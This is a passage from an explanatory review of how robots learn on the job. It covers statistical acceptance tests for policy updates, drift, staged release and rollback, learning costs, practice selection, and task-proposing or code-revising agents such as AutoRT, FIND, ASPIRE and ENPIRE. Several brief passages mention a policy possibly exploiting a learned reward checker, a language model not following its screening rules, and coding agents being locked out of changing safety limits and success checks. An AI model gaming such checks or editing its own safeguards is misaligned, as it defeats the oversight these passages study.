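Partial credit speeds up the decision because it distinguishes a robot that places four of five items from one that never moves, even though both fail the task. On five simulated tasks, a test of fixed length would have used 2,000 rollouts, while STEP needed 1,280 with plain success and failure, and N-SCORE needed 598 with partial credit. On five real tasks, the fixed test would have used 500 rollouts, while STEP needed 376 and N-SCORE needed 286.

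Partial credit can be misleading in an acceptance test, though, because a new policy might place more items per box on average but close fewer lids. If the customer pays for closed boxes, engineers can use partial credit to drop weak candidates quickly, but they need to count closed boxes before release.

### Keeping the old policy unless the evidence is strong

A test that finds no difference doesn't show that an update is harmless, as the results of 68% and 76% illustrate. It is safer for the robot to keep its current policy unless the data show that the new one is good enough.

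Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built such a rule for learning from recorded rollouts:

1. The user chooses the lowest acceptable performance and the largest acceptable chance of error, δ.
2. A program searches for a promising new policy using a fifth of the recorded rollouts.
3. It uses the remaining rollouts for one test of that policy, which gives a lower bound on its performance at confidence 1 − δ.
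4. If the lower bound reaches the acceptable level, the program returns the new policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays.

The 118 successes in 120 tests give an observed success rate of 98.3%, but the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 94.8%. Under the rule, an owner who requires at least 90% would accept the update, while one who requires 95% would have to keep the old policy or run more tests.

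Thomas and colleagues can even test a policy that has never run, using rollouts made by the old one. Each recorded result gets a weight, which is the product, over all the choices in the rollout, of

(probability of the choice under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy).

If the old policy gave each of a rollout's ten recorded choices a probability of 0.5 and the new policy gives each 0.6, the rollout's weight is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, because the new policy would produce it about six times as often.

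Mountain Car is a standard simulated problem in which a car with a weak engine must build up momentum to climb a hill. On this problem, the strictest version of the test could approve an improvement after 900 rollouts, while a version that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the recorded results needed as few as 50. The resampling version's guarantee is only approximate, but every version wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time on this problem, below the 5% limit.

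For long robot tasks the weights become unusable. A phone-packing rollout contains about 150 one-second movements. If each contributes a factor of 1.2, the rollout's weight is 1.2¹⁵⁰, or about 750 billion, so a single rollout could outweigh all the others. Humanoid points out that for policies that, like its own, refine a movement from random noise, computing the exact probability of a movement is impractical during training. Engineers working with VLAs will therefore mostly have to run the new policy on real robots or in a simulator and apply the same rule to the results.

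*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a similar rule for a driving policy. The vehicle adopts a new policy only if the lower bound on its estimated performance is above the current policy's estimated performance. Being more cautious about the new policy is sensible, but the rule ignores uncertainty in the estimate for the current one. If the current policy happened to do badly in the test data, a slightly worse replacement could pass.

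### Separate limits on harm

A single performance score can hide a rise in safety violations. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) proposes what it calls Seldonian algorithms, which let the user define an undesirable outcome and limit the chance that learning makes it more common. In symbols, the algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where g is the new policy's expected amount of harm minus the old policy's. The user only has to recognize the harm when it happens. For a packing robot, that could mean counting the rollouts in which the gripper exceeds its force limit.

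The paper tests this in a simulation of insulin doses for a person with type 1 diabetes. A standard learning algorithm often proposed treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. In 200 simulated trials, the Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a treatment, and it found safe improvements with three to six months of data.

This limit is relative to the old policy. If a robot already hits a shelf in 5% of its rollouts, an update passes if it keeps that rate at 5%. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that doing better than an unsafe policy is not enough, and an owner would also need a fixed upper limit.

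### Changing little where data are thin

An update can also score well on average because it does well in common situations, yet do worse in a rare one. Zhou and colleagues cite work that limits changes to a policy where there is little evidence. A simple version counts how often each movement appears in the recordings and keeps the old policy's rate for any movement below a minimum count. Suppose the minimum is 50 examples, and a robot has tried grip A 400 times, grip B 120 times and grip C 6 times. If the old policy uses grip C in 5% of rollouts, training may shift use between A and B, but grip C stays at 5%, even if all six attempts went well.

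Counting works for a short list of grips. But a robot that relies on camera images almost never sees exactly the same situation twice, so a program has to group similar situations before counting them, and it can group them wrongly.

Thomas and colleagues limit the change everywhere by mixing the two policies:

mixed policy = α × new policy + (1 − α) × old policy.

If the old policy chooses a movement 40% of the time and α is 0.5, the mixed policy chooses it between 20% and 70% of the time, whatever the new policy does. The program picks α by checking which value still works well on data left out of the search. On Mountain Car, this cut the rollouts required for the strictest test from 900 to 400, because the search stopped producing candidates that looked excellent on the small training set and then failed.

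### How drift undermines the evidence

All these guarantees assume that the future resembles the period when the robot collected its data. Thomas and colleagues state this assumption and say their guarantees are only approximate when it is false.

Sudden changes are often easy to notice, but *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) warns that slow ones can be "more *deceptive*" and can make methods that ignore them more likely to release unsafe policies. Suppose worn gripper pads lower the success rate of a fast grip by half a percentage point a week. After 20 weeks of recording, the average matches the success rate from about ten weeks ago, so it overstates today's rate by about five percentage points. More data from the same period would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

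The paper's own method accounts for changes over time, but its guarantee requires performance to follow a smooth trend. Gradual wear could meet that requirement, but a camera suddenly knocked out of position wouldn't.

### Running the old policy at the same time

Testing the old policy alongside the new one protects more directly against drift. In KinetIQ Ascend, about 10% of rollouts use a frozen reference policy, usually the one from before training. Humanoid uses these rollouts only for monitoring.

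In one run, the learning policy's average reward, which is close to its success rate, rose from about 0.60 to about 0.75. The reward of an unchanged reference policy rose by just as much over the same period because conditions had become easier. The training had achieved nothing, but without the reference policy it would have looked like a clear success.

Conversely, if the new policy stays at 80% while the reference policy falls from 80% to 65%, the training has offset a 15-point decline.

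Running the reference policy in only 10% of the rollouts takes little robot time but makes the comparison less precise. With 1,000 rollouts and success rates near 80%, a split of 900 and 100 gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on the difference, compared with about 5 for an even split. A small share is reasonable for monitoring during training, but an even split is better for the final acceptance test. Choosing the policy for each rollout at random also helps, because a reference policy that ran only at night would face different lighting and operators.

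Comparing an update with a policy frozen at the start shows how much the robot has gained in total. To show whether the update is better than the one before, the test also has to include the policy the robots are using now.

### Risk adds up over repeated updates

The rule for adding up risks over many trials also applies to repeated acceptance tests. If each of k tests has a chance δ of approving a bad policy, the chance that at least one does so is at most

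k × δ.

With 50 updates and a risk of 0.1% each, the limit on the total risk is 5%. With the more usual 5% per test, it reaches 100% after 20 updates. The original paper by Thomas and colleagues gave this limit as 2δ for any number of updates, where δ is the risk per update, so endless updating would have seemed to add little risk. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the limit to kδ, where k is the number of updates. The true risk may be lower, but the tests are not independent, because each new policy learns partly from the same data.

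Rejected updates count too, because every test of a bad policy is a chance to approve it by mistake.

An owner can start from the total and divide it. If the owner plans 50 tests and accepts a 5% risk overall, each test gets 0.1%. If nobody knows how many tests there will be, the shares can shrink, with test number k getting

5% / [k × (k + 1)].

These shares add up to 5% even if the robot never stops learning. The table lists how many failure-free rollouts each test would need to show that the failure rate is below 1%.

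| Test | Equal shares for 50 tests | Shrinking shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 688 (risk 0.1%) | 368 (risk 2.5%) |
| 2nd | 688 (risk 0.1%) | 477 (risk 0.83%) |
| 10th | 688 (risk 0.1%) | 766 (risk 0.045%) |
| 50th | 688 (risk 0.1%) | 1,079 (risk 0.002%) |

Cutting the risk from 5% to 0.1% makes a test 50 times stricter but only 2.3 times as long. The number of tests adds more to the total, since fifty tests of 688 rollouts each take 34,400 rollouts. It therefore makes sense to combine many small changes into a few updates.

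Testing can also cause harm, even if no bad policy is approved. Zhou and colleagues point out that rejected trials, recoveries and resets carry physical risks. For example, a robot that tests 50 updates and rejects them all has still made thousands of movements with unproven policies.

### Why the same test gets weaker

Picking the best of many test results favors lucky ones, as it did with the 100 grips in the flawed world model. If 20 candidates all have a true success rate of 90% and each is tested in 120 rollouts, the best will typically score about 95%.

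Reusing test data across updates has a similar effect. Thomas and colleagues describe two versions of their method for repeated updates. One discards its test data after each approved policy, while the other keeps the data and adds to it. The kept data have already influenced which policy the robot used, what it recorded next and therefore what the next candidate looks like. Strictly, the guarantee covers this second version only until the policy first changes. The researchers still recommend it because larger test sets allow faster progress and they expect the bias to be small. Their low error rates support this for short simulated problems with a limited number of updates, but are weaker evidence for a robot that updates every week for years.

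An acceptance test can become less informative if it reuses the same conditions, even though real robots produce new results on every run. Suppose the test always places the phone box in the same 40 positions. Each update that passes has done well in those positions, and engineers who look at the failures will collect more data there. After many rounds, the policy may handle those positions almost perfectly but do no better than before in others.

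Zhou and colleagues note that hiding the test from the robot doesn't fully prevent this, because the results still influence which updates are kept. They recommend limiting how much feedback reaches training and using fresh tests, or a statistical correction, for the final evaluation. Engineers could draw new positions and objects for every test, and send only the decision to accept or reject the update back to training.

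### A sequence of checks

An update can also fail in ways that a success rate doesn't capture. Nguyen and colleagues propose that each one should pass several checks in order, with the cheapest first:

1. **Size.** The update may change the robot only by a limited amount, so that any harm is small enough to notice and reverse.
2. **Prediction.** A physics simulator or world model tests the updated robot before the real one moves.
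3. **No regression.** The update must not make any skill on a protected list of safety skills worse.
4. **Purpose.** The robot's goals must still match what its operator and users want.

The robot adopts the update only after that. People can pause the process, restore an earlier version, and block changes to certain parts, such as a proven walking controller.

The first limit can vary with uncertainty. After a technician replaces a gripper, the world model has little data on the new one, so the limit may allow only small corrections to the robot's grasps. It can widen as the robot gains experience and the model's predictions improve. This works only if the model estimates its uncertainty accurately. World models also make errors, so the second check is unreliable on its own. An outdated description of the robot's body can cause both checks to fail.

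The third check protects skills such as stopping when a hand enters the robot's path. Nguyen and colleagues found no humanoid system that enforces this check, but some other robot systems partly do. Zhou and colleagues describe two, RPG and HarnessPAI, that accept a change only after retesting tasks the robot could already do. Another system, KnowBody, suspends rules that depend on an old estimate of the robot's body until new tests confirm them.

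The check would be hard to enforce because ordinary work rarely tests a safety skill. If a hand enters the robot's path once in 1,000 rollouts, even 3,000 rollouts test the response only about three times, so engineers have to stage such events, for example with a dummy hand.

Tests also have to allow for chance. With 20 protected skills and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a harmless update would have a 64% chance of failing at least one test if the tests were independent. A strict rule against any measured decline would block most good updates. The rule can instead allow a small decline, but the smaller the allowed decline, the more trials are needed. If the old and updated policies both succeed 95% of the time, it takes about 1,470 trials of each to have an 80% chance of showing that the success rate has not fallen by more than two points.

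If engineers compare each update only with the version just before it, the losses allowed by a margin can add up. Ten updates that each lose one point would all pass a two-point limit, but together they would lose ten points. Engineers can prevent this by comparing every update with the same frozen reference policy or with a fixed minimum.

Nguyen and colleagues present the sequence as a framework and report no experiment with it. Running every check after every update may also be impossible. Zhou and colleagues warn that complete retesting can require more trials than a team can run and can itself cause harm. They suggest working out which earlier evidence an update has invalidated and repeating only the tests that produced it. An update to the grasping module would then require new force tests, while evidence about the emergency stop might still hold. It is hard to know what an update has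 affected, especially when all the robot's skills share the same parameters. The effects are easier to judge when the update changes only a separate add-on module rather than the whole policy.

### Releasing an update in stages

Zhou and colleagues distinguish accepting an update from releasing it. Later learning builds on an accepted update. Robots may use a released update for physical work under stated conditions. This work can include restricted trials to collect more evidence. A team might release an update first to one robot behind a fence, then to a few supervised robots, and later to the whole fleet.

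Suppose an update causes a serious collision once in 1,000 rollouts, and each of 100 robots performs 200 rollouts a day. If all of them receive the update at once, the owner can expect 20 collisions on the first day. If only two receive it, the owner can expect fewer than three in a week. The chance of at least one collision in this smaller trial is 33% on the first day and 94% over seven days, so a one-day trial would miss the problem about two times out of three. How long a trial should last depends on how rare a problem the owner wants to catch, and for very rare problems no small trial is long enough.

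The test has to cover the combination of parts that will run together, which Zhou and colleagues list as the policy, the software that processes sensor data, the connection to the motors, the monitor and the backup controller. A policy that passed with one runtime filter has to be tested again if the filter changes. The test conditions should also be kept on record so that the robot's monitoring can detect when the robot is working outside them.

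### What going back can and cannot undo

If an update performs badly after release, the owner can return to an earlier version if someone saved it. The saved version has to include the policy, the monitor with its alarm settings, and the calibration, because an old policy running with a new monitor is an untested combination. The switch also has to happen at a safe moment, since a robot that changes policies while holding a heavy container with both arms may drop it.

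Reverting to the old policy can't repair physical damage, and it may not restore the robot's earlier performance. If a collision bent the gripper, nobody has tested the old policy on the robot in its current condition, so that policy needs its own acceptance test before the robot returns to normal work.

If recordings from the bad period stay in the training data without a label, the next update may learn the same fault. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping records that link each version to the conditions it worked in, the interventions it needed and the results.

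Because some damage is permanent, Nguyen and colleagues want a physical safeguard to back up all the checks. Their example is SafeFall, which predicts when a humanoid can no longer avoid falling and switches to a policy that spreads the impact and protects fragile parts. Its developers tested it on a full-size robot, using ropes to make the robot fall at 3 meters per second.

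## What does learning on the job cost, and how can the cost be capped?

An update can pass its acceptance test and still cost more than it saves. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends combining operating costs, including those of failed attempts and of learning, into a single cost per success. In simple form,

cost per completed task = (running costs + cost of failures + share of the learning cost) / number of completed tasks.

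The last item in the brackets is the cost of a training run divided by the number of tasks that benefit from it. A $3,000 run adds 3 cents to the cost of each task if the robot completes 100,000 of them before the job changes, but 60 cents if it completes only 5,000.

### What the 96-robot run used

*Learning from Fleet Experience* gives no prices, but it reports most of the quantities for the day 96 robots learned to pack phones.

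| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Robot time | about 660 hours |
| Rollouts to label and reset | 9,834 |
| New demonstrations or corrections | none |
| Faults | 30, on 22 robots |
| Robot time lost to faults | 8.3 hours (1.3%) |
| Data-center processors | 48, for seven to eight hours |

The number of operators is not reported. The fleet finished 24 rollouts a minute, so if labelling and resetting took 30 seconds per rollout, which is only a guess, that work would have kept 12 people busy all day.

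On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were carrying out the task at any moment. The robots spent the other third of their time, more than 200 hours in total, waiting, probably mostly for resets and labels. That is about 25 times as much time as they lost to faults, so faster resets would have saved far more robot time than more reliable robots would have.

Most of the faults had little to do with wear. Nineteen began with a computer or the network, and two with a robot that wasn't ready, such as one that was switched off. The other nine were hardware faults in the chassis, joints, batteries or sensors, or about one for every 73 robot-hours. All nine occurred on six robots. A single day is too short to measure wear, and the study gives no repair costs.

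The loss stayed at 1.3% because the software restarted each failed robot without stopping the others. If every fault had stopped the whole fleet for five minutes, the robots would have completed about 14% fewer rollouts, according to a replay of the day's records.

Some robot companies want their customers' staff to teach the robots. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) describes a plastics business whose own team taught robots to wash, cure and dry 3D-printed parts. This could replace expensive programmers, but Reimagine Robotics has not published how many hours the teaching takes.

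### When does an update pay for itself?

Suppose a packing robot completes 1,000 cycles a day and each failure costs $2. An update that cuts the failure rate from 5% to 2% would prevent 30 failures and save $60 a day. A $3,000 training run would then pay for itself in 50 days.

Suppose the robot practises for a week while it works and fails 8% of the time instead of 5%. The 210 extra failures cost $420, which raises the total to $3,420. The update then takes 57 days to pay for itself, or 64 days counting the week of practice.

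Some runs also produce no usable update, as when small fleets ended up with worse policies. If only half the runs succeed, each accepted update costs $6,840 on average and takes 114 days to pay for itself.

The same arithmetic gives a spending cap. If the owner expects to use the update for 90 days, it will save $5,400. Subtracting $420 for the extra failures leaves $4,980, so the owner should spend less than that on the run, including the acceptance test. *An LLM-Driven Closed-Loop Autonomous Learning Framework for Robots Facing Uncovered Tasks* (2026) derives the general rule that a one-time learning cost is justified if the robot will reuse what it learned often enough.

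A supervisor can prevent most failures during practice. In *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026), people watched a robot arm and took over when necessary as it learned to put a pen in a holder, place a nut on a peg and route a cable through two clips. The robot often failed on its own, but with a person's help it completed 98% of 1,009 practice attempts.

The value of supervision depends on how much each failure costs. In the illustration, a supervisor paid $30 an hour for seven eight-hour days costs $1,680. Cutting the failure rate that week from 8% to 2% prevents 420 failures, which saves $840 at $2 each. Supervision would pay for itself during the week only if each failure cost more than $4, although the supervisor's corrections may also improve the policy.

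### Practising what will help most

One way to limit spending is to choose carefully what the robot practises. In 2024 Kumar, Silver and colleagues, in *Practice Makes Perfect*, described a method for robots with free time between jobs, called Estimate, Extrapolate and Situate (EES). The robot starts with a fixed set of skills, and practice only adjusts settings such as where it grips an object or how fast it sweeps. EES chooses each practice attempt in three steps:

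1. **Estimate** how often each skill succeeds now.
2. **Extrapolate** how much one more attempt would improve it.
3. **Situate** that improvement in the jobs people give the robot, and practise the skill that would help those jobs most.

Suppose a job requires the robot to pick up a brush, which works 90% of the time, and then sweep, which works 50% of the time. The whole job succeeds 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time. If practice would raise picking up the brush to 95%, the job would succeed 47.5% of the time. If it would raise sweeping to 60%, the job would succeed 54% of the time, so the robot practises sweeping. It doesn't practise a skill that fails often but cannot improve, such as balancing a ball on a slanted table.

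The researchers tested EES on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. After 240 uses of its skills, its success rate at placing a ball and a ring on a slanted table rose from 0% to 80%. Its success rate at clearing toys into a bin rose from 53% to 93%. Each figure comes from 15 tests, and each practice run took one to three hours of robot time. In simulation, EES learned faster than other ways of choosing what to practise, but they did not test those alternatives on the real robot.

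EES looks only one attempt ahead, so it can practise the wrong skill. *Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 20 practice attempts. One skill alone earns a reward of 1, while two others used together earn 4. Each skill initially succeeds 10% of the time and improves by 10 percentage points per attempt. One attempt at the first skill raises its expected reward from 0.1 to 0.2, while one attempt at either of the others raises the pair's expected reward only from 0.04 to 0.08 (0.2 × 0.1 × 4). EES therefore practises the first skill and ends with a reward of 1, although nine attempts at each of the other two would have earned 4.

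Their method plans all its practice attempts together. With 30 attempts on a real robot, it practised starting a toaster. With 60, it practised opening and closing a microwave door to make oatmeal, which earned twice the reward. In a simulated task with many skills, even random practice did better than EES, which had no way to choose what to practise when no single attempt was expected to bring an improvement. The newer method can also waste attempts if it initially overestimates how quickly the robot will learn.

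A robot may also need practice only in certain situations. For one of Ankile and colleagues' policies, 95% of the failures came from 25% of the starting positions. Their method, Mulligan, therefore returns the objects to the starting positions from which the policy failed in test rollouts. It uses the remaining practice rollouts for positions far from any tried before. If a correction would teach only recovery, such as picking up a dropped nut, the person correcting the robot also demonstrates the whole task from the same start.

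The team compared this with random starting positions, using the same number of supervised rollouts and the same method of learning from corrections. Averaged over all rounds, Mulligan raised success by 12 percentage points with the pen, 11 with the nut and 6 with the cable. This is good evidence from a real robot that a fixed amount of practice improves success more when it targets known failures.

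The number of rollouts doesn't measure all of the work, though. On the pen task, people steered the robot for about 21 minutes with Mulligan and 14 minutes with random positions, because full demonstrations take longer than corrections. Mulligan's recordings were still about 8% shorter in total, so it took no extra time for a person who had to watch throughout. The practice budget also left out the 50 test rollouts needed in each round to find the failures.

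### Asking for help only when needed

A person who watches one robot all day costs the same whether the robot needs help twice or 200 times. A failure detector can reduce the cost per robot by letting one person look after several robots.

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system and tests it on real robots. A detector compares the policy's internal features with those from successful demonstrations. If even the closest demonstration is too different, the robot calls an operator. It then moves back to an earlier point in the rollout while the operator restores the scene and takes over. Three robots folding towels at once produced more than twice as much correction data as one robot did in the same time.

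The detector averaged nearly 95% accuracy over four tasks. In a separate comparison, it scored about 95% at pouring marbles but only 80% at hanging a mug. Some alarms came late, and an unusually slow grasp could trigger a false alarm.

False alarms limit how much the number of calls falls as the robot improves. On the marble task, the detector caught 98% of failures and raised a false alarm in 9% of successful rollouts. If it performed equally well on the packing robot in the illustration, a failure rate of 5% would lead to about 132 calls a day, 83 of them false. An update that cut the failure rate by 60%, to 2%, would reduce calls by only 20%, to about 105 a day, 86 of them false.

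*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates how busy one operator would be with ten robots. On its test-tube task, a single robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work, or about 3% of the time. Ten such robots would take up 31% of the operator's time. Across the four tasks, the estimates range from 8.5% to 31%. Nobody tested this with ten robots, and an average does not show how long a robot would wait for help. If the robots needed help independently of one another, two or more would need it at once about 4% of the time on the test-tube task. A shared fault, such as a network failure, could stop all ten at once.

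An owner can also limit the number of interventions. The alarm threshold can be raised until the operator has time for all the calls, but the detector then misses more failures. ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method that *Learning from Fleet Experience* cites, reserves a limited number of interventions for unfamiliar or risky situations. Ankile and colleagues' tests on a real arm limited the number of supervised rollouts, but not how often the person could intervene in them.

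### Do robots need less help over time?

In most of the published runs, operators control the robot for a smaller share of the time as it learns, although the decline varies by task. In Ankile and colleagues' experiments with random starting positions, that share fell over five rounds from 21% to 12% with the pen and from 30% to 12% with the nut. With the cable, it fell only from 44% to 35%, and the final policy routed the cable through both clips without help in 18% of tests.

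ARMADA's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, which requires constant human supervision. ARMADA's rate started higher, partly because moving back and restoring the scene requires more help at first.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* reports another large decline in human control. People controlled the robot in 58% of the phone-packing data from the teaching stage, but in 4.5% of the data the team later collected for its comparison with RECAP. The share also fell on the other four tasks. These declines overstate the effect of learning because the team deliberately included rollouts without corrections in the later data.

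These runs lasted only a few rounds on fixed tasks, so they do not show whether the need for help stays low over months of new products and worn parts. Even a robot that needs no corrections may need someone to reset the scene after every practice rollout. Practicing during production avoids some of this work, because each finished box leaves and the next one arrives anyway.

### Deciding when to stop

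Once a robot's performance levels off, further practice costs money without improving it. Spot's success rate at clearing toys had reached 93% after 120 uses of its skills, and another 120 uses brought no measurable gain. EES partly accounts for this by no longer selecting skills that it predicts won't improve further.

Stopping at the first disappointing result can be a mistake, however, as RECAP's temporary drop in throughput at box assembly showed.

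In the illustration, reducing the failure rate by one percentage point saves $20 a day, or $1,800 over 90 days. If another day of practice costs $600, it has to lower the failure rate by at least a third of a point to break even. For a robot that already succeeds 98% of the time, confirming such a small gain would take about 25,000 test rollouts with each policy. So an owner usually can't tell exactly when practice stops being worthwhile, and a spending limit set in advance is easier to enforce than a rule to stop at that point.

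Moving practice to simulation lowers some of these costs. MIT EECS's *Helping robots practice skills independently to adapt to unfamiliar environments* suggests combining real and simulated practice to speed up EES, though the team had not yet tried it. F4R has repaired failures on a real arm this way, with little human work. Simulated practice also avoids the $420 of extra failures in the illustration, but the owner still pays for computing and for tests on the real robot.

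## Can a robot choose its own tasks and improve the way it learns?

EES chooses which skill a robot should practise next, but people still set the jobs it is practising for. A more open-ended robot would also find its own tasks and might revise how it learns. Researchers have built robots that do parts of both.

### AutoRT: proposing tasks and screening them

An early large trial took place at Google DeepMind. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, used language models to propose tasks for one-armed mobile robots in offices, kitchens and cafeterias. Each robot repeated the same cycle:

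1. The robot drove to a place with objects in it, and a vision-language model described the scene.
2. A language model proposed a list of tasks.
3. A language model then screened the list. For each task it either chose who or what should carry it out (a person driving the robot remotely, a scripted program for picking things up, or a VLA called RT-2) or gave a reason to reject it.
4. The robot attempted one of the remaining tasks, chosen at random.

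Steps 2 and 3 both used a written "robot constitution". Its general rules adapt Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Its safety rules discourage tasks that involve people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment. Other rules describe the robot's body and exclude tasks it can't do because they involve heavy objects or need two arms.

Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts. In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, the researchers judged 228 (88%) to be safe and feasible. The screening passed 214 tasks, of which 200 (93%) were safe and feasible. It rejected only 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks, along with 28 suitable ones. The people driving the robots refused the other 14 unsuitable tasks.

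The rules made a bigger difference in scenes that the team had set up to elicit unacceptable tasks, with lifelike toy animals, sharp objects or people in view. Without the rules, 18% of the proposed tasks were acceptable, compared with 83% of the tasks that passed screening when the rules were used in both steps. Ahn and colleagues warn that a language model may not follow its instructions, so they also used conventional safety controls and had one person supervise every three to five mobile robots. Screening also covers only the description of a task, so the arm can still hit someone while doing something that sounds harmless, such as putting a cup on a shelf.

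AutoRT was designed to collect varied data and did not choose tasks by how much the robot would learn from them. The scripted program made about 95% of the attempts and succeeded in 21% of them. Adding the new data to an older policy's training raised the policy's success at picking up objects from unfamiliar heights only from 0 to 3 out of 24 attempts.

### FIND: practising what often fails

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FIND, a method that chooses tasks based on the policy's weaknesses. It uses a fixed library of eight tasks in four pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down. Nobody has to reset the scene after each attempt, because an open drawer is the starting point for closing it.

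Before each attempt, a vision-language model examines the scene, and FIND excludes every task that is impossible there. Each remaining task gets a weight

w = max(ε, 1 − p),

where p is its success rate over the last 20 attempts and ε is a small minimum. The chance of choosing a task is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. Suppose the robot could open the drawer (p = 0.9), put a cube in a bowl (p = 0.5) or hang up the mug (p = 0.1). The weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so it practises the drawer 7% of the time, the cube 33% and the mug 60%. The minimum weight means that the robot still occasionally tries tasks it has mastered, which reveals any forgetting.

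This rule reduces practice on easy tasks, but it gives the highest weight to tasks that the policy can never complete (p = 0). FIND avoids wasting time on such tasks only because people chose tasks that the policy could already do some of the time. Weighting by p(1 − p) would favor tasks that the robot completes about half the time and exclude impossible ones, but it would also exclude a task that the robot was about to master. EES deals with this by estimating how much each skill would improve with practice.

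FIND leaves its VLA, π0.5, unchanged and trains a small second policy that adds limited corrections to the VLA's movements. The robot uses a correction only if the learned value estimate for the corrected movement is sufficiently higher than for the original. The vision-language model provides the reward by comparing pictures taken before and after the attempt.

Over five training runs, the average success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and needed a person to rearrange the scene 30 times, usually because an object had landed in an awkward position. Its longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. The training ran on one workstation with a single graphics card.

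The vision-language model judged all 100 test pairs of pictures correctly. This is much better than the best score in FailBench, but the tasks here were few and familiar. Near the end of training, the model estimated the success rate at 70.4%, close to the figure people gave, so there is no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the model's errors.

FIND chooses its tasks from a library, so it can't invent useful new ones, and it can choose a dangerous one only if someone has put it there. AutoRT could invent tasks, but its screening missed almost half of the unsuitable ones. Fang and colleagues leave larger and more open-ended sets of tasks to future work.

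### ASPIRE: storing repairs as written skills

A robot can also improve through changes to the software around its learned models. In *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system developed at Nvidia, a language model writes ordinary programs that call existing functions for recognizing objects, planning paths and moving the arm. When a program fails, the language model repairs it and may save the repair for other tasks.

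In one simulated task, a robot had to drive to a radio on a table and pick it up, but it never got close enough. ASPIRE recorded the inputs, results and camera images of each function call. The record showed that the robot had recognized the radio, but the path planner kept returning errors because the program chose stopping points too close to the table. The language model changed the program to try approaches from several angles, and the robot then picked up the radio.

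The repair became an entry in a shared skill library. Each entry describes what the failure looks like, when the repair applies and what to do, sometimes with a short piece of code. An entry joins the library only after a fresh agent has used it to repeat the success on the original task. For persistent failures, ASPIRE also tries several programs and builds on the best ones.

With the language model Claude Opus 4.6, ASPIRE succeeded 72% of the time on 60 simulated tasks with altered layouts or instructions. An earlier coding agent succeeded 18% of the time, and π0.5 succeeded 13% of the time. With the newer Claude Opus 5.5, ASPIRE succeeded 99% of the time on 80 tasks.

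Much of that second gain came from the better language model, not from the robot's experience. On ten of the tasks, starting with an empty library, success was 56% with the older model and 99% with the newer one. Replacing the language model is an outside upgrade, so it does not count as self-improvement. In a separate run on the same ten tasks, the newer model used a library carried over from task to task. Success was similar, at 97%, but the cost per task was about $13 instead of $18.

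The library helped more when ASPIRE had to write a program for an unfamiliar task without any debugging. The team built libraries from different numbers of short tasks and tested them on 20 longer ones. With the older model, success rose from 5% with an empty library to 14% with skills from 25 tasks, 22% with 50 and 31% with 90. But success on one task with a stove and a pot fell from 68% to 26% when the library grew from 50 tasks to 90. Lu and colleagues test each entry only when they add it, and they acknowledge that entries can become outdated or misleading.

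They also gave three skills from simulation to a coding agent programming a different, real two-armed robot. Tokens are the units of text a language model processes, so their number indicates how much computing the model uses.

| Real task | Success without the skill | Success with the skill | Tokens without the skill | Tokens with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 9 million | 5 million |
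| Lifting a soda can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 62 million | 7 million |
| Opening and pushing a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 335 million | 82 million |

In another test, the real robot learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. It failed to solve the cube in its first session and solved it in the next two. The time per completed turn fell from 17 minutes to 8 and then 3, and the estimated language-model cost per turn fell from $16.85 in the first session to $2.89 in the last. These drops probably overstate how much the robot learned, because work such as inspecting the cube was spread over 3 turns in the first session and 25 in the last. A person provided the initial guidance, scrambled the cube and reset the scene between sessions.

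With Claude Opus 5.5, the 60 simulated tasks cost about $650 in total and took 10,555 rollouts, or about 176 per task. That many attempts would be much harder to run on a real robot.

### ENPIRE: letting coding agents revise the training code

ASPIRE adds skills without changing how it finds them. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets coding agents change the training procedure.

For each task, people first help the agents build safety limits, an automatic reset and an automatic check of success. For threading a zip tie, people provided a few minutes of labelled successes and failures. An agent used these to develop a check that uses two camera views to determine whether the strap passes through the head. Once the second stage begins, the agents cannot change the limits, the reset or the check.

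In that stage, an agent reads research papers, changes the training code, trains a policy and tests it on a real robot. It studies the failures and tries another change. The team had eight stations, each with two arms, one graphics card and its own agent. The agents shared their code through Git, a system that records every change, and could copy ideas that had worked at other stations.

The robots pushed a T-shaped block into position, inserted pins into 4 mm holes, seated graphics cards in a motherboard and cut zip ties. The main result is a 99% success rate, but a rollout counted as a success if the robot completed the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot with only a 44% chance of success on each try would reach 99%, since 1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99. The 99% figure therefore can't be compared with success rates for single attempts. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering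 from a failed try is itself valuable, which is true where a failed try does no damage.

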